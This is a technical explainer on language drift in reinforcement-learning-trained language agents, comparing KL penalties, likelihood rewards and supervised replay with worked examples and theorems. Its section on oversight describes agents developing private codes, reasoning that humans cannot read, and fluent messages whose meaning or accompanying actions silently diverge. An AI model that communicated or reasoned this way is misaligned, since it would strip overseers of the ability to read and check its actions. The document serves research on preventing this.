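# Keeping fine-tuned language agents readable: language-model priors, likelihood penalties and the "does this look like English" constraint

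## Why an agent rewarded only for success stops writing English

A language agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes text to accomplish a task, such as striking a bargain, translating a sentence or solving a mathematics problem. Developers usually train the model first to imitate text that people wrote, and then to score well on the task. The second stage makes the agent better at the task, but it can also change how the agent writes. Its sentences may lose grammatical structure, it may repeat phrases or give ordinary words private meanings, and in bad cases a person can no longer follow the text. Researchers call this movement away from human usage *language drift*. An *anchor* is any method used to keep the agent's writing close to human text during training, such as a penalty for unusual wording or continued practice on human sentences.

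### From imitation to reward

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the text so far. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities given to its tokens. Training on human text raises the probability the model gives to the tokens people actually wrote. After enough training, the model can write by drawing each token from its predictions, and the result reads much like the text it learned from.

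The same probabilities yield a measure of how ordinary a text looks, called *perplexity*. For a text of T tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

If a model gives every token in a message a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, the same as if there were four equally likely tokens at each step. Under a model of English, fluent English has low perplexity and gibberish has high perplexity. Perplexity measures only how expected the words are, so a false sentence can easily score better than a true one if its wording is more predictable.

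In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model under training goes by the name of *policy*: a probability distribution over what it writes next. The policy writes a message, the task runs its course, and a number comes out. This number, the *task reward*, might be the points won in a negotiation, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It takes no account of how the text reads. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, written θ. In the most common family of algorithms, policy gradients, the adjustment has this shape:

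$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here s is the situation and the text so far, and a is what the policy π wrote. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make a more probable. Ψ measures how well things went, often as the reward minus an average. Training therefore makes a message more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse.

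The simplest versions of this training give every word in a message the same credit. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) trains two agents on a question-and-answer game and credits each utterance with the reward given at the end. A stray repeated word in a winning message therefore becomes more likely, along with the words that helped win. Such accidents tend to average out over many games, but the update has no term that pulls the wording back once it has moved.

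To say how far a policy has moved, researchers compare it with a *reference model*, a frozen model of human-like text, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The standard yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Suppose the next word in a picture caption can only be "child" or "punk". The reference model gives "child" 90% and "punk" 10%, while the trained policy gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the policy had stayed at 90% and 10%. If the reference model had given "punk" only 0.1%, the divergence would be about 2.76, because it grows quickly when the policy often writes what the reference model would hardly ever write. The order of the two models also matters, and putting the reference model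 first changes the 0.51 to 0.37. According to Lambert, the usual penalty in language-model training puts the policy first.

### Many codes earn the same reward

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses the smallest case of drift, a game with two players and two buttons. An instructor sees either a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and presses a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square, and both players earn the reward when the executor presses the correct button, whatever the message was. Two codes therefore earn the same perfect score. In one, the messages keep their English meanings. In the other, the meanings are swapped, so the instructor sends "push blue" for a triangle and the executor presses red.

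Agents that start out using English can still lose it. Jacob and colleagues modeled each player as a single probability, that of following the English convention, and proved that reward training ends in the swapped code whenever the two probabilities initially add up to less than one. Suppose an executor obeys the message 60% of the time and a poorly trained instructor picks the right message only 30% of the time. The executor can score better by treating each message as its opposite, while the instructor can score better by improving its English. The pressure on the executor is stronger because the instructor is further from 50% than the executor is, so the players end up with the swapped code. The proof does not extend to large neural networks, but the weakness it exposes is in the reward, not in the players.

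Real agents can choose from far more messages. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained translation agents with a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴³ different ten-token messages, hardly any of them English sentences. A partner that learns at the same time can adjust to many codes, so the pair can settle on one that no person would recognise. Facebook's negotiation bots, which were rewarded for the points they won in a bargain, are the best-known example. Parts of English are also redundant for a given task. If a partner needs only the noun, the agent gets no extra reward for the article and the verb. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) write in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* that such agents "have no incentive to preserve the initial language structure".

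A model can drift away from English even when it has no partner to communicate with. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*, before it gives its answer. Developers often train such models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores only whether the final answer is correct. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out that the training objective adds up the probability of the right answer over every possible chain of thought. A clear derivation and a string of fragments therefore count equally if both end in the right answer.

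A reward can also unintentionally favor a language other than the intended one. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes training environments that do not require answers in an Indic language such as Hindi, so the model can drift away from it. In groups of answers that mixed scripts, those in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. Given such a gap, policy-gradient updates steadily push the model toward Latin script.

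Sullivan and Koller note that RLVR permits drift but does not by itself cause it, so drift is not inevitable in a particular run. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own output favours, among the many solutions to a new task, those closest in KL divergence to the model it started from. The two findings are compatible, because training can tend to stay near the starting model even when the reward allows it to move away. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise, with support from experiments on small models, that this tendency protects the language when the model could nearly do the task already, but that a task demanding new behaviour brings new wording with it. If they are right, the risk of drift is greatest where developers have the most to gain from reinforcement learning.

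Kottur and colleagues trained pairs of agents from scratch, with no initial language, and found that most of the codes the agents invented earned near-perfect rewards but made no sense to a human reader. An agent that starts from English is different because it can lose the language it already has, and the developer has a record of its original English.

### Grammatical text can still be meaningless

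Adding a bonus for text that looks like English may not be enough to fix this, and Lee and colleagues made up a small example to show why. An agent has to tell its partner about two elephants and a lion, and each message below satisfies the constraint beside it.

| Constraint during training | Message for "2 elephants and 1 lion" |
|---|---|
| None | floopy globber |
| Grammar only | democracy is a political system |
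| Grammar and meaning | a pair of elephants and a large feline |

Two agents can agree that either "floopy globber" or a sentence about democracy stands for the animals. A language model won't penalize the second message, because it is good English and the model has no access to the animals. Ruling it out takes a constraint that connects the words to what they describe, and Lee and colleagues used pictures. The third message does not repeat the original wording either, but a person who reads it knows which animals to expect. *Readability* requires that a person can take from the text the meaning on which the agent acts.

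Language can drift in three ways, and the remedies differ. *Structural drift* is the loss of grammar and fluency. Lu and colleagues give the example of "is it a cat?" becoming "is cat?", which a person can still understand. In *semantic drift*, the words stay the same but their meanings change. The "punk" in the KL example comes from an agent trained by Lee and colleagues, which used "punk" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the correct English had "child", although no training text linked the two. In *functional drift*, the messages keep their ordinary meaning but the agent's actions no longer match them, as when an agent agrees to a deal and then carries out a different trade.

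The third kind is the hardest to catch, because the text shows no fault. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) describes a closely related problem called pragmatic drift. In the paper's game, a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was fluent but true of both pictures, so a person could only guess. The listening agent picked correctly, presumably because the two agents had come to use the sentence to convey more than its ordinary English meaning.

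### Why readability matters

Most of these agents eventually have to communicate with people, and a good score with a trained partner is a poor guide to how well they will do it. Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a pair of agents on the task reward alone, without any English to start from. On the harder pictures, the listening agent chose correctly 98% of the time. Human listeners who received the same speaker's messages were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing between two pictures. Milder drift is a nuisance too, and Sullivan and Koller report that users of current models find the odd phrasing frustrating enough to share workarounds, including tools that translate a model's prose into plain English.

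Oversight is the more serious reason to keep agents readable. People who supervise agents read the messages agents send each other, and they read chains of thought for signs of what a model is about to do. Illegible reasoning, which researchers have found in released models, removes this means of oversight. Semantic and functional drift may be worse for an overseer than gibberish, because gibberish is easy to notice, while a fluent message whose meaning has changed gives the overseer no reason to be suspicious.

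Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, accept that human language helps people interpret and supervise a system, but argue that it is a bad channel between machines. A model's internal state is a long list of continuous numbers, and many different states produce the same sentence, so each exchange loses information and errors build up. They may well be right about this inefficiency, but their argument does not show how anyone would supervise agents that communicated in some other way. Because readability can compete with performance, any assessment of an anchor should include how much performance is lost by using it.

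Every method for keeping agents readable should then be judged on whether the text stays fluent and whether it keeps its meaning. Text keeps its meaning if a person who takes the words at face value will be right about what the agent does. Perplexity under a separate language model is a rough measure of fluency. Checking meaning requires something outside the text, such as a known correct translation or a person who has to act on the message.

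## What a likelihood term and a KL penalty each select for

Developers who want an agent to succeed at its task and still write English usually add a second term to the quantity that training maximises. Write m for a message, R(m) for the task reward it earns, and E for an average over the messages the policy π writes. The *likelihood reward* pays the agent for messages to which a language model gives a high probability:

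$$J_{\text{likelihood}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(m)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log p_{\text{LM}}(m)]$$

The *KL penalty* charges the agent for moving away from the reference model:

$$J_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(m)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

*Supervised replay* goes on training the policy on human-written text alongside the reward updates. As a loss, which training makes as small as possible, it is

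$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(m)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\log \pi(m)]$$

The coefficients β and α set how much weight English gets relative to points. A perfectly trained agent would write quite different things under each of the three objectives.

### The missing entropy term

Splitting the logarithm in the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log p(m)] - H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_m \pi(m)\log\pi(m)$$

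H is the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. It is zero for an agent that always writes the same message and about 1.10 for one that picks evenly among three messages. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this identity as a lemma. If both objectives use the same language model, the KL penalty is therefore the likelihood reward plus β times the entropy.

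Without the entropy bonus, the objective is an average of the scores R(m) + β log p(m), weighted by the policy's probabilities. This average is highest when all the weight is on the top-scoring message, so the best policy under a likelihood reward repeats a single message every time the same situation comes up (or chooses among a handful, if several tie exactly). If every message had the same R(m), the best policy would always produce the most probable sentence under the language model. That sentence is likely to be short, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The translation agents of Lee and colleagues, trained with a likelihood reward, did come to overuse the most common words, even though their objective also contained an entropy bonus with its own weight.

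The KL penalty used for text came from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then trained a copy of it with rewards for obeying rules of melody, such as staying in key. A second copy stayed frozen and supplied the probability of each note. The penalty came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller is penalized for departing from some default behaviour. Jaques and colleagues compared it with the likelihood reward and noted that the likelihood version learns a deterministic policy, which is poorly suited to writing melodies. After training, they therefore restored randomness by sampling notes with probabilities based on the network's value estimates.

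With that repair, the difference nearly disappeared. Listeners liked the likelihood version's melodies about as much as those from the better of two KL versions, and they preferred both to the original network's output. A network trained only on the melody rules ended up playing notes that the frozen copy predicted no better than chance among its 38 options. The missing entropy term is a defect of the likelihood reward, but a developer can partly compensate for it by other means.

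### Where the KL penalty settles

The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple form, and the derivation takes three lines. Since R equals β log exp(R/β), the reward fits inside the logarithm of the penalty:

$$J_{\text{KL}} = -\beta\sum_m \pi(m)\log\frac{\pi(m)}{p_{\text{ref}}(m)\,e^{R(m)/\beta}}$$

The denominator does not sum to one over all messages, so divide it by its total, Z, and call the result π*:

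$$\pi^*(m) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(m)\,e^{R(m)/\beta}, \qquad J_{\text{KL}} = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference model with each message's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

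Training moves toward this optimum but may stop some way short of it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the KL penalty to OpenAI's GPT-2 and used the formula to estimate how much reward was attainable at each distance from the reference model. After two million training samples, their policies earned well below the estimated reward, but longer training closed most of the gap.

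### Three messages in a negotiation

Suppose an agent bargaining over some objects can send one of three messages. The first is a polite, modest offer that has probability 0.60 under the reference model and earns 6 points. The second is a firmer offer that has probability 0.399 and earns 7 points. The third is a string of gibberish that has probability 0.001 and earns 10 points, because the partner happens to respond to it by giving everything away.

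At β = 1 the three products are 0.60 × e⁶ ≈ 242, 0.399 × e⁷ ≈ 438 and 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares in the table's second row.

| β | Best policy under a likelihood reward | Best policy under a KL penalty (modest / firm / gibberish) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | modest offer, always | 55% / 45% / 0.2% |
| 1 | firm offer, always | 34% / 62% / 3% |
| 0.5 | gibberish, always | 9% / 45% / 46% |
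| 0.25 | gibberish, always | 0.01% / 0.2% / 99.7% |

Both objectives rank the messages by the same score, R + β log p. Maximizing the likelihood reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring message, while the KL penalty spreads it according to the scores, so a close runner-up keeps nearly as much probability as the winner. This helps at β = 0.5, where the gibberish scores highest by less than 0.01. When β is low, the KL penalty is no safer than the likelihood reward.

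Two messages are equally likely under π* when their products are equal, and taking logarithms gives the switch point:

$$\frac{R_2 - R_1}{\beta} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(m_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(m_2)}$$

The gibberish earns 3 points more than the firm offer and is 399 times less probable. The natural logarithm of 399 is 5.99, so the gibberish overtakes the firm offer when β falls below 3/5.99, about 0.50. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives this condition and checks it in a simulation with two rewarded regions. The formula predicts a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy changed its preference between 0.15 and 0.10.

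The reward enters this formula directly, but the reference probability enters only through its logarithm. If a better reference model gave the gibberish a tenth of its former probability, the switch point would move only from 0.50 to 0.36, whereas doubling the points at stake would move it to 1.0. β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, so a coefficient that kept one agent readable can't be assumed to work on the next task.

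The KL penalty works best when messages earn equal rewards. If two messages earn the same reward, their ratio under π* is their ratio in the reference model, whatever the value of β. So if a game rewards English and a private code equally, any nonzero penalty keeps π* from shifting towards the code. This holds only if the reward for each message stays fixed, which it does not when the partner is also learning.

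*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty rules out collapse, since π* gives every message some probability if the reference does. This is correct, but that probability can be negligible in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with β at 0.001, which they describe as a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two messages more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, even if the reference gives both the same probability. They propose raising the reward of every good message by just enough to cancel the penalty on the improbable ones. If 7 points count as good in the negotiation, the gibberish becomes exactly as likely as the firm offer, and its share at β = 1 rises from 3% to 39%.

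*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that without a penalty the policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the negotiation, that would mean gibberish 43% of the time. Both methods aim for variety among high-scoring answers, which is sensible in mathematics or drug design. But variety doesn't ensure readability, because several of an agent's ways of winning may depend on text that nobody can read.

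### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, a belief about what to write before any reward is observed. The factor exp(R/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. With a small β, the reward counts as very strong evidence.

The reading separates two causes of gibberish that look alike in an agent's output. Either training never reached π*, or π* itself is mostly gibberish. At β = 0.25 in the negotiation, an agent that writes gibberish 99.7% of the time has learned exactly what its developer specified, so a better optimiser would not help. The reward may also be at fault. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not correct for errors in the reward when extreme errors are too common.

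Korbak and colleagues also describe targets that multiply the prior by a yes-or-no test, such as whether a text is free of curse words, which suggests another kind of anchor. Text that fails the test gets probability zero, and the rest keeps its relative proportions. A readability test of this kind would exclude the gibberish at any β, however many points it earned, whereas a penalty only lowers its score. But the developer would need a reliable test for readable text.

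Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning. They observe that maximising reward without a divergence term degrades the text, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, and they conclude that the divergence is responsible for the good results. The argument is persuasive for fluency but, as they acknowledge, gives a developer little help in choosing β.

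### Holding the distance instead of the price

Ziegler and colleagues ran into that problem in practice. Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so comparing them told little. In some experiments they therefore fixed the distance they wanted and let β move. After each step t they computed

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

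With a target of 10, a measured divergence of 9 gives an error of −0.1 and lowers β by 1%. A divergence of 12 raises β by 2%, and so does a divergence of 20, because the clip function limits the error to between −0.2 and 0.2. Doubling β takes at least 35 steps, so a single noisy measurement changes it little, but the controller also responds slowly to a sudden collapse.

The KL targets were 10 for continuing a story in a happy tone and 6 for vivid description, in continuations of 24 tokens. A divergence of 10 means that the log-ratio averages 10, so the trained model's continuations were typically some 22,000 times more probable under it than under the reference. This is about 0.4 per token, which a consistent change of tone can easily produce. An agent could also reach a divergence of 10 by always writing one fixed sentence that the reference model would write once in 22,000 attempts. The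 target limits the total amount of drift but not the kind. As expected, Ziegler and colleagues found that policies allowed to move further from the reference earned more reward and wrote less natural text.

### What the reference model can see

Lee and colleagues took their likelihood reward from a general model of English. That model did not receive the French sentence the agent was translating, so the reward could not penalise a fluent message about the wrong subject. The reference model used by Ziegler and colleagues received the same input as the policy and gave the probability of a continuation following that input.

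Bayes' rule shows how much this adds. For a message m in a situation s,

$$\log p(m \mid s) = \log p(m) + \log\frac{p(s \mid m)}{p(s)}$$

The first term on the right measures how ordinary the message is as English. The second measures how well the message fits the situation. It is positive if reading the message would make a person think the situation more likely, and negative if it would make them think it less likely. A general language model supplies only the first term.

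In the two-button game, a general model of English gives "push red" and "push blue" about the same likelihood, so its scores don't distinguish the English code from the swapped one. Now suppose that a reference model which sees the triangle gives "push red" 95% and "push blue" 5%. For each triangle, an instructor using the swapped code incurs a penalty 2.94β larger than one using English. If both codes earn the same reward, this difference is enough to favor English. It may not be enough if the executor has already learned the swapped code, because the English message then loses the game, and the difference in penalty has to outweigh the lost points.

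Ziegler and colleagues deliberately relied on this second term. They asked human raters to judge only the style of a continuation and used the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. But the penalty can preserve only distinctions that the reference model has learned. If the reference model gave the two buttons equal odds because it had seen too few instructions, it would be no better than the general model. No version of the penalty penalizes functional drift, because none includes what the agent does after speaking.

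### One odd word or a thousand

Token probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. The KL divergence for a whole message is therefore the expected sum of the token-by-token divergences along the text the policy writes (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*).

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if a reasoning model departs from its reference at a constant fraction of positions, the total divergence grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens with a modest divergence of 0.1 at each token has a total of 100. If a correct answer earns 1 point, that reward outweighs the penalty only when β is below 0.01. An agent that writes ordinary English except for one use of a code word, to which the reference gives a probability of 0.1%, adds only 6.9 to the total. A whole-message penalty is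 thus much better at preventing pervasive bad grammar than at preventing a single word from changing its meaning. Dividing the total by the number of tokens removes the advantage against bad grammar, since long stretches of odd text are then penalized no more than short ones.

Lee and colleagues found that rewarding likelihood at each word worked less well than rewarding it once for the whole sentence. They guess that the agent attended to the frequent signal about English and neglected the rarer one about the task.

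A subtler error arises in programs that compute a separate loss for each token. An ordinary early word can lead the policy into a passage that the reference model would never produce, and the full gradient assigns some of the later penalty to that word. Tang and Munos show that token-level losses omit this part of the gradient, so they correct each unlikely word but not the earlier choice that led to it.

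### Which distribution comes first

The usual penalty, which puts the policy first, is called *reverse KL*. Putting the reference first gives *forward KL*, which averages over what the reference model would write. Supervised replay also minimises a forward KL, because the average of −log π over human text equals the forward KL from human text to the policy, plus a constant that training cannot change. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* likewise describes supervised training as minimising a forward KL to its data, and penalised reinforcement learning as minimising a reverse KL to the reward-weighted reference.

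With forward KL as the penalty, both GX-Chen and colleagues and Tang and Munos give the best policy as

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(m) = \frac{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(m)}{\Lambda - R(m)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the negotiation at β = 1, Λ comes to just over 10. The modest offer gets 0.60/4, or 15%, and the firm offer gets 0.399/3, or 13%. The remaining 72% goes to the gibberish, against 3% under reverse KL.

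This is because forward KL penalizes the agent for giving low probability to what the reference model writes, but doesn't directly penalize it for writing something else. The agent has to keep some probability on English but can distribute the rest freely. Even if the reference model gave the gibberish a probability of exactly zero, the agent would still write it about 72% of the time under forward KL, and never under reverse KL. At the low coefficient of 0.25, however, forward KL preserves more English, reserving 7% for the two English offers compared with 0.3% under reverse KL. Replay with human text drawn from the same situations and a weight of α = β has the same optimum as forward KL. Real networks may do better than these figures suggest, since training on one English sentence also affects similar ones, which a formula for three separate messages ignores.

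Some developers have been using forward KL without intending to. Programs can't sum over all possible texts, so they estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. Let r be the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. One estimate is −log r. Another is r − 1 − log r, which has the same average and usually less noise. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward, or put it in the loss and differentiate it. Tang and Munos show that differentiating it generally gives the wrong gradient, because this ignores the policy's influence on which tokens are sampled. For the first estimate, the resulting gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference. For the second, which the popular algorithm GRPO uses, it is the gradient of a forward KL at each token. Over a whole text, it does not match the gradient of any standard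 divergence, because the policy, not the reference, wrote the preceding words.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) used each combination to train two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Differentiated in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −log r | correct gradient, stable | zero on average, often unstable |
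| r − 1 − log r | wrong gradient, training collapsed | per-token forward KL, stable |

The setting with the correct gradient scored higher than the other stable setting. For the Qwen model at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training material. For Llama, the larger gain was on mathematics. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) each derive a corrected version of the second estimate that has the right value and token-level gradient. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy, not prose quality, so their experiments provide no evidence about which setting produces better prose. But they do show that knowing a paper used a KL penalty with some β is not enough to determine what anchored the model.

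In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) choose forward KL deliberately, because they blame reverse KL for models that find fewer distinct solutions after training and forget other skills. Their method, DPH-RL, has the model answer every question eight times before training. It stores a correct answer for each question the model nearly always gets right, then applies a forward-KL loss to those answers during training to preserve what the model could already do. On the remaining questions, it uses the task reward without a divergence penalty.

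Llama 3.1 8B was trained to write database queries and then tested on mathematics, with between 8 and 64 attempts per problem. The original model solved 60.4% of the problems on average. After training, the average was 48.5% with reverse KL, 52.4% with plain GRPO and 61.0% with the forward-KL version of DPH-RL. On the database task, the forward and reverse versions scored almost the same.

GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. They argue that the variety of the best policy depends on the reward scale, the reference probabilities and β, and much less on direction. In the later conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they claim that under common settings the best policy concentrates on a single high-reward region in either direction. But their argument concerns perfectly trained policies, and Li and colleagues stopped training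 their networks well before that point. DPH-RL also changes the training data along with the divergence, so comparing it with reverse KL does not isolate the effect of direction. Better evidence comes from a series of intermediate divergences within the same method. As these moved towards forward KL, the share of database problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 69.1% to 70.4% on one benchmark and from 80.1% to 83.6% on another. Direction therefore seems to have some effect, but a smaller one than the headline comparison suggests.

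Li and colleagues recommend a version that uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. This divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The cap keeps training steady but also makes the penalty a weak deterrent. In the negotiation at β = 1, the gibberish earns 3 points more than the best English message and the penalty is at most 0.69, so the best policy writes gibberish more than three quarters of the time.

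The larger worry for readability is that DPH-RL anchors the model only on questions it could already answer and leaves its wording unconstrained on the hard ones. If Sullivan and Koller are right that new wording appears along with new behaviour, the model's language is most likely to drift on those hard questions.

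## What has been proved about the limits of these penalties

In October 2026 Sullivan and Koller published three theorems about language drift in reasoning models. The third states that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. They conclude that developers who want better models will have to accept more drift, which would mean that no anchor can keep a model readable without making it worse at its task. The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends on measuring divergence in one particular direction.

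### Three theorems about drift

The theorems describe a reasoning model as a distribution π(z, y | x) over pairs of a chain of thought z and an answer y, given a question x. P stands for what people would write in response to the same question. Drift is the average divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

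The distribution of human text is the first argument, so this is a forward KL divergence, which is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any text a person might write.

The proofs count any sequence of models as a run of RLVR if the average probability of the right answer never falls, and as a run of supervised training if the fit to the training texts never gets worse, so they don't depend on a particular training algorithm. Sullivan and Koller assume that texts have a maximum length and that people, training data and models all give at least a tiny probability to every possible text.

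The first theorem is that answer-only reward permits unlimited drift. The proof uses a model that, for each question, always writes the chain of thought people would be least likely to write and then gives the right answer. Increasing proportions of this model are blended into the starting model. The share of right answers never falls, so the blends count as a training run. Meanwhile, the probability that the blends assign to everything else people write shrinks towards zero, and the drift grows without limit.

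The unlikely chain of thought makes the result sound worse than it is. The same proof works for a model that always writes the most typical human derivation, because the probability of all other derivations still shrinks to zero. Unlimited drift in this sense includes both a model that writes in a private code and one that gives the same clear explanation every time.

Supervised training, by contrast, has a finite limit on drift. If D is the distribution of the training texts, the log-ratio inside the divergence splits in two:

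$$\ln\frac{P}{\pi} = \ln\frac{P}{D} + \ln\frac{D}{\pi}$$

The first part does not change during training. The second can become large only if the model assigns too little probability to texts in the training data, but that would worsen its fit, which the definition rules out.

The limit depends on the data and can be too high to be useful. Suppose 99% of the training texts are gibberish and 1% are ordinary human writing. A model that reproduces this mix perfectly writes gibberish 99% of the time, but its drift is only ln 100, about 4.6. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a supervised run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. Shenfeld and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning left its scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised training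 to the same level on the new task lowered them substantially.

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theorem to explain their finding that reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting model. When the reward is 0 or 1, a policy-gradient step amounts to keeping the successful outputs and fitting the policy to them. Under idealised conditions, repeating this step leads to the always-successful policy with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting model, even without a penalty. As they note, neural networks do not meet these conditions, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a real run.

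The third theorem concerns the cost of a limit. If R(π) is the average reward, then for every cap ε on drift there is a looser cap δ such that

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta} R(\pi) \;>\; \max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon} R(\pi)$$

The proof starts from a perfect model, which always gives the right answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so the perfect model's drift is infinite. Blending a little of the perfect model into the best model that satisfies the cap produces a model that earns more reward. The blend must exceed the cap, because the capped model was already the best one allowed. The blend's drift is still finite, because it retains part of the capped model, so some looser cap allows it.

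### A readable model with infinite drift

This proof does not depend on the chain of thought, so it would also work for a model that writes only an answer. If people answer "7 × 8" with 56 95% of the time and with 54 the other 5%, a model that always answers 56 has infinite drift because it never answers 54. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their theorem may be entirely in the answers, but they still count it as language drift.

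A model can in fact earn full reward while writing nothing but human text. Suppose people solve a hard problem once in every 1,000 attempts. Collect a very large number of attempts, discard those with a wrong answer, and train a model to reproduce the rest exactly. Every text this model writes is one that a person could have written, and every answer is right. Its forward divergence from human text is infinite, since it never writes the failed attempts. Its reverse divergence is small. If p is the share of human attempts that succeed, filtering raises the probability of each successful text m from P(m) to P(m)/p, and so

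$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P) = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\ln\frac{P(m)/p}{P(m)} = \ln\frac{1}{p}$$

For p = 1/1,000, the divergence is about 6.9 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Shenfeld and colleagues show in a lemma that no other always-correct model is closer to human text when divergence is measured in this direction.

The table compares models on the same problem. It assumes that people would write the gibberish with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

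| What the model writes | Right answers | Forward KL (human text first) | Reverse KL (model first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attempts, unfiltered | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Human attempts, filtered until 1% are wrong | 99% | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Human attempts, filtered until one in a million is wrong | 99.9999% | 13.8 | 6.9 |
| Human attempts, all wrong ones removed | 100% | infinite | 6.9 |
| Gibberish and then the right answer 99% of the time, unfiltered human attempts otherwise | 99% | 4.6 | 228 |

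The model that writes gibberish is right as often as the one that writes clear human derivations, and it has drifted no further as measured by forward KL. A cap on forward KL therefore can't exclude the gibberish model without also excluding the readable one. Reverse KL easily separates the two.

A cap on reverse KL reduces the achievable reward only when it is set below a certain level. On this problem, a cap of 3 nats would hold the model to about 53% right answers, but a cap of 6.9 nats allows 100%, and loosening it further gains nothing. A KL penalty leads to the same kind of text. Because every right answer earns the same reward, the optimal policy derived by Korbak and colleagues keeps the successful texts in the same proportions as in human writing. At β = 0.087, it would answer correctly 99% of the time.

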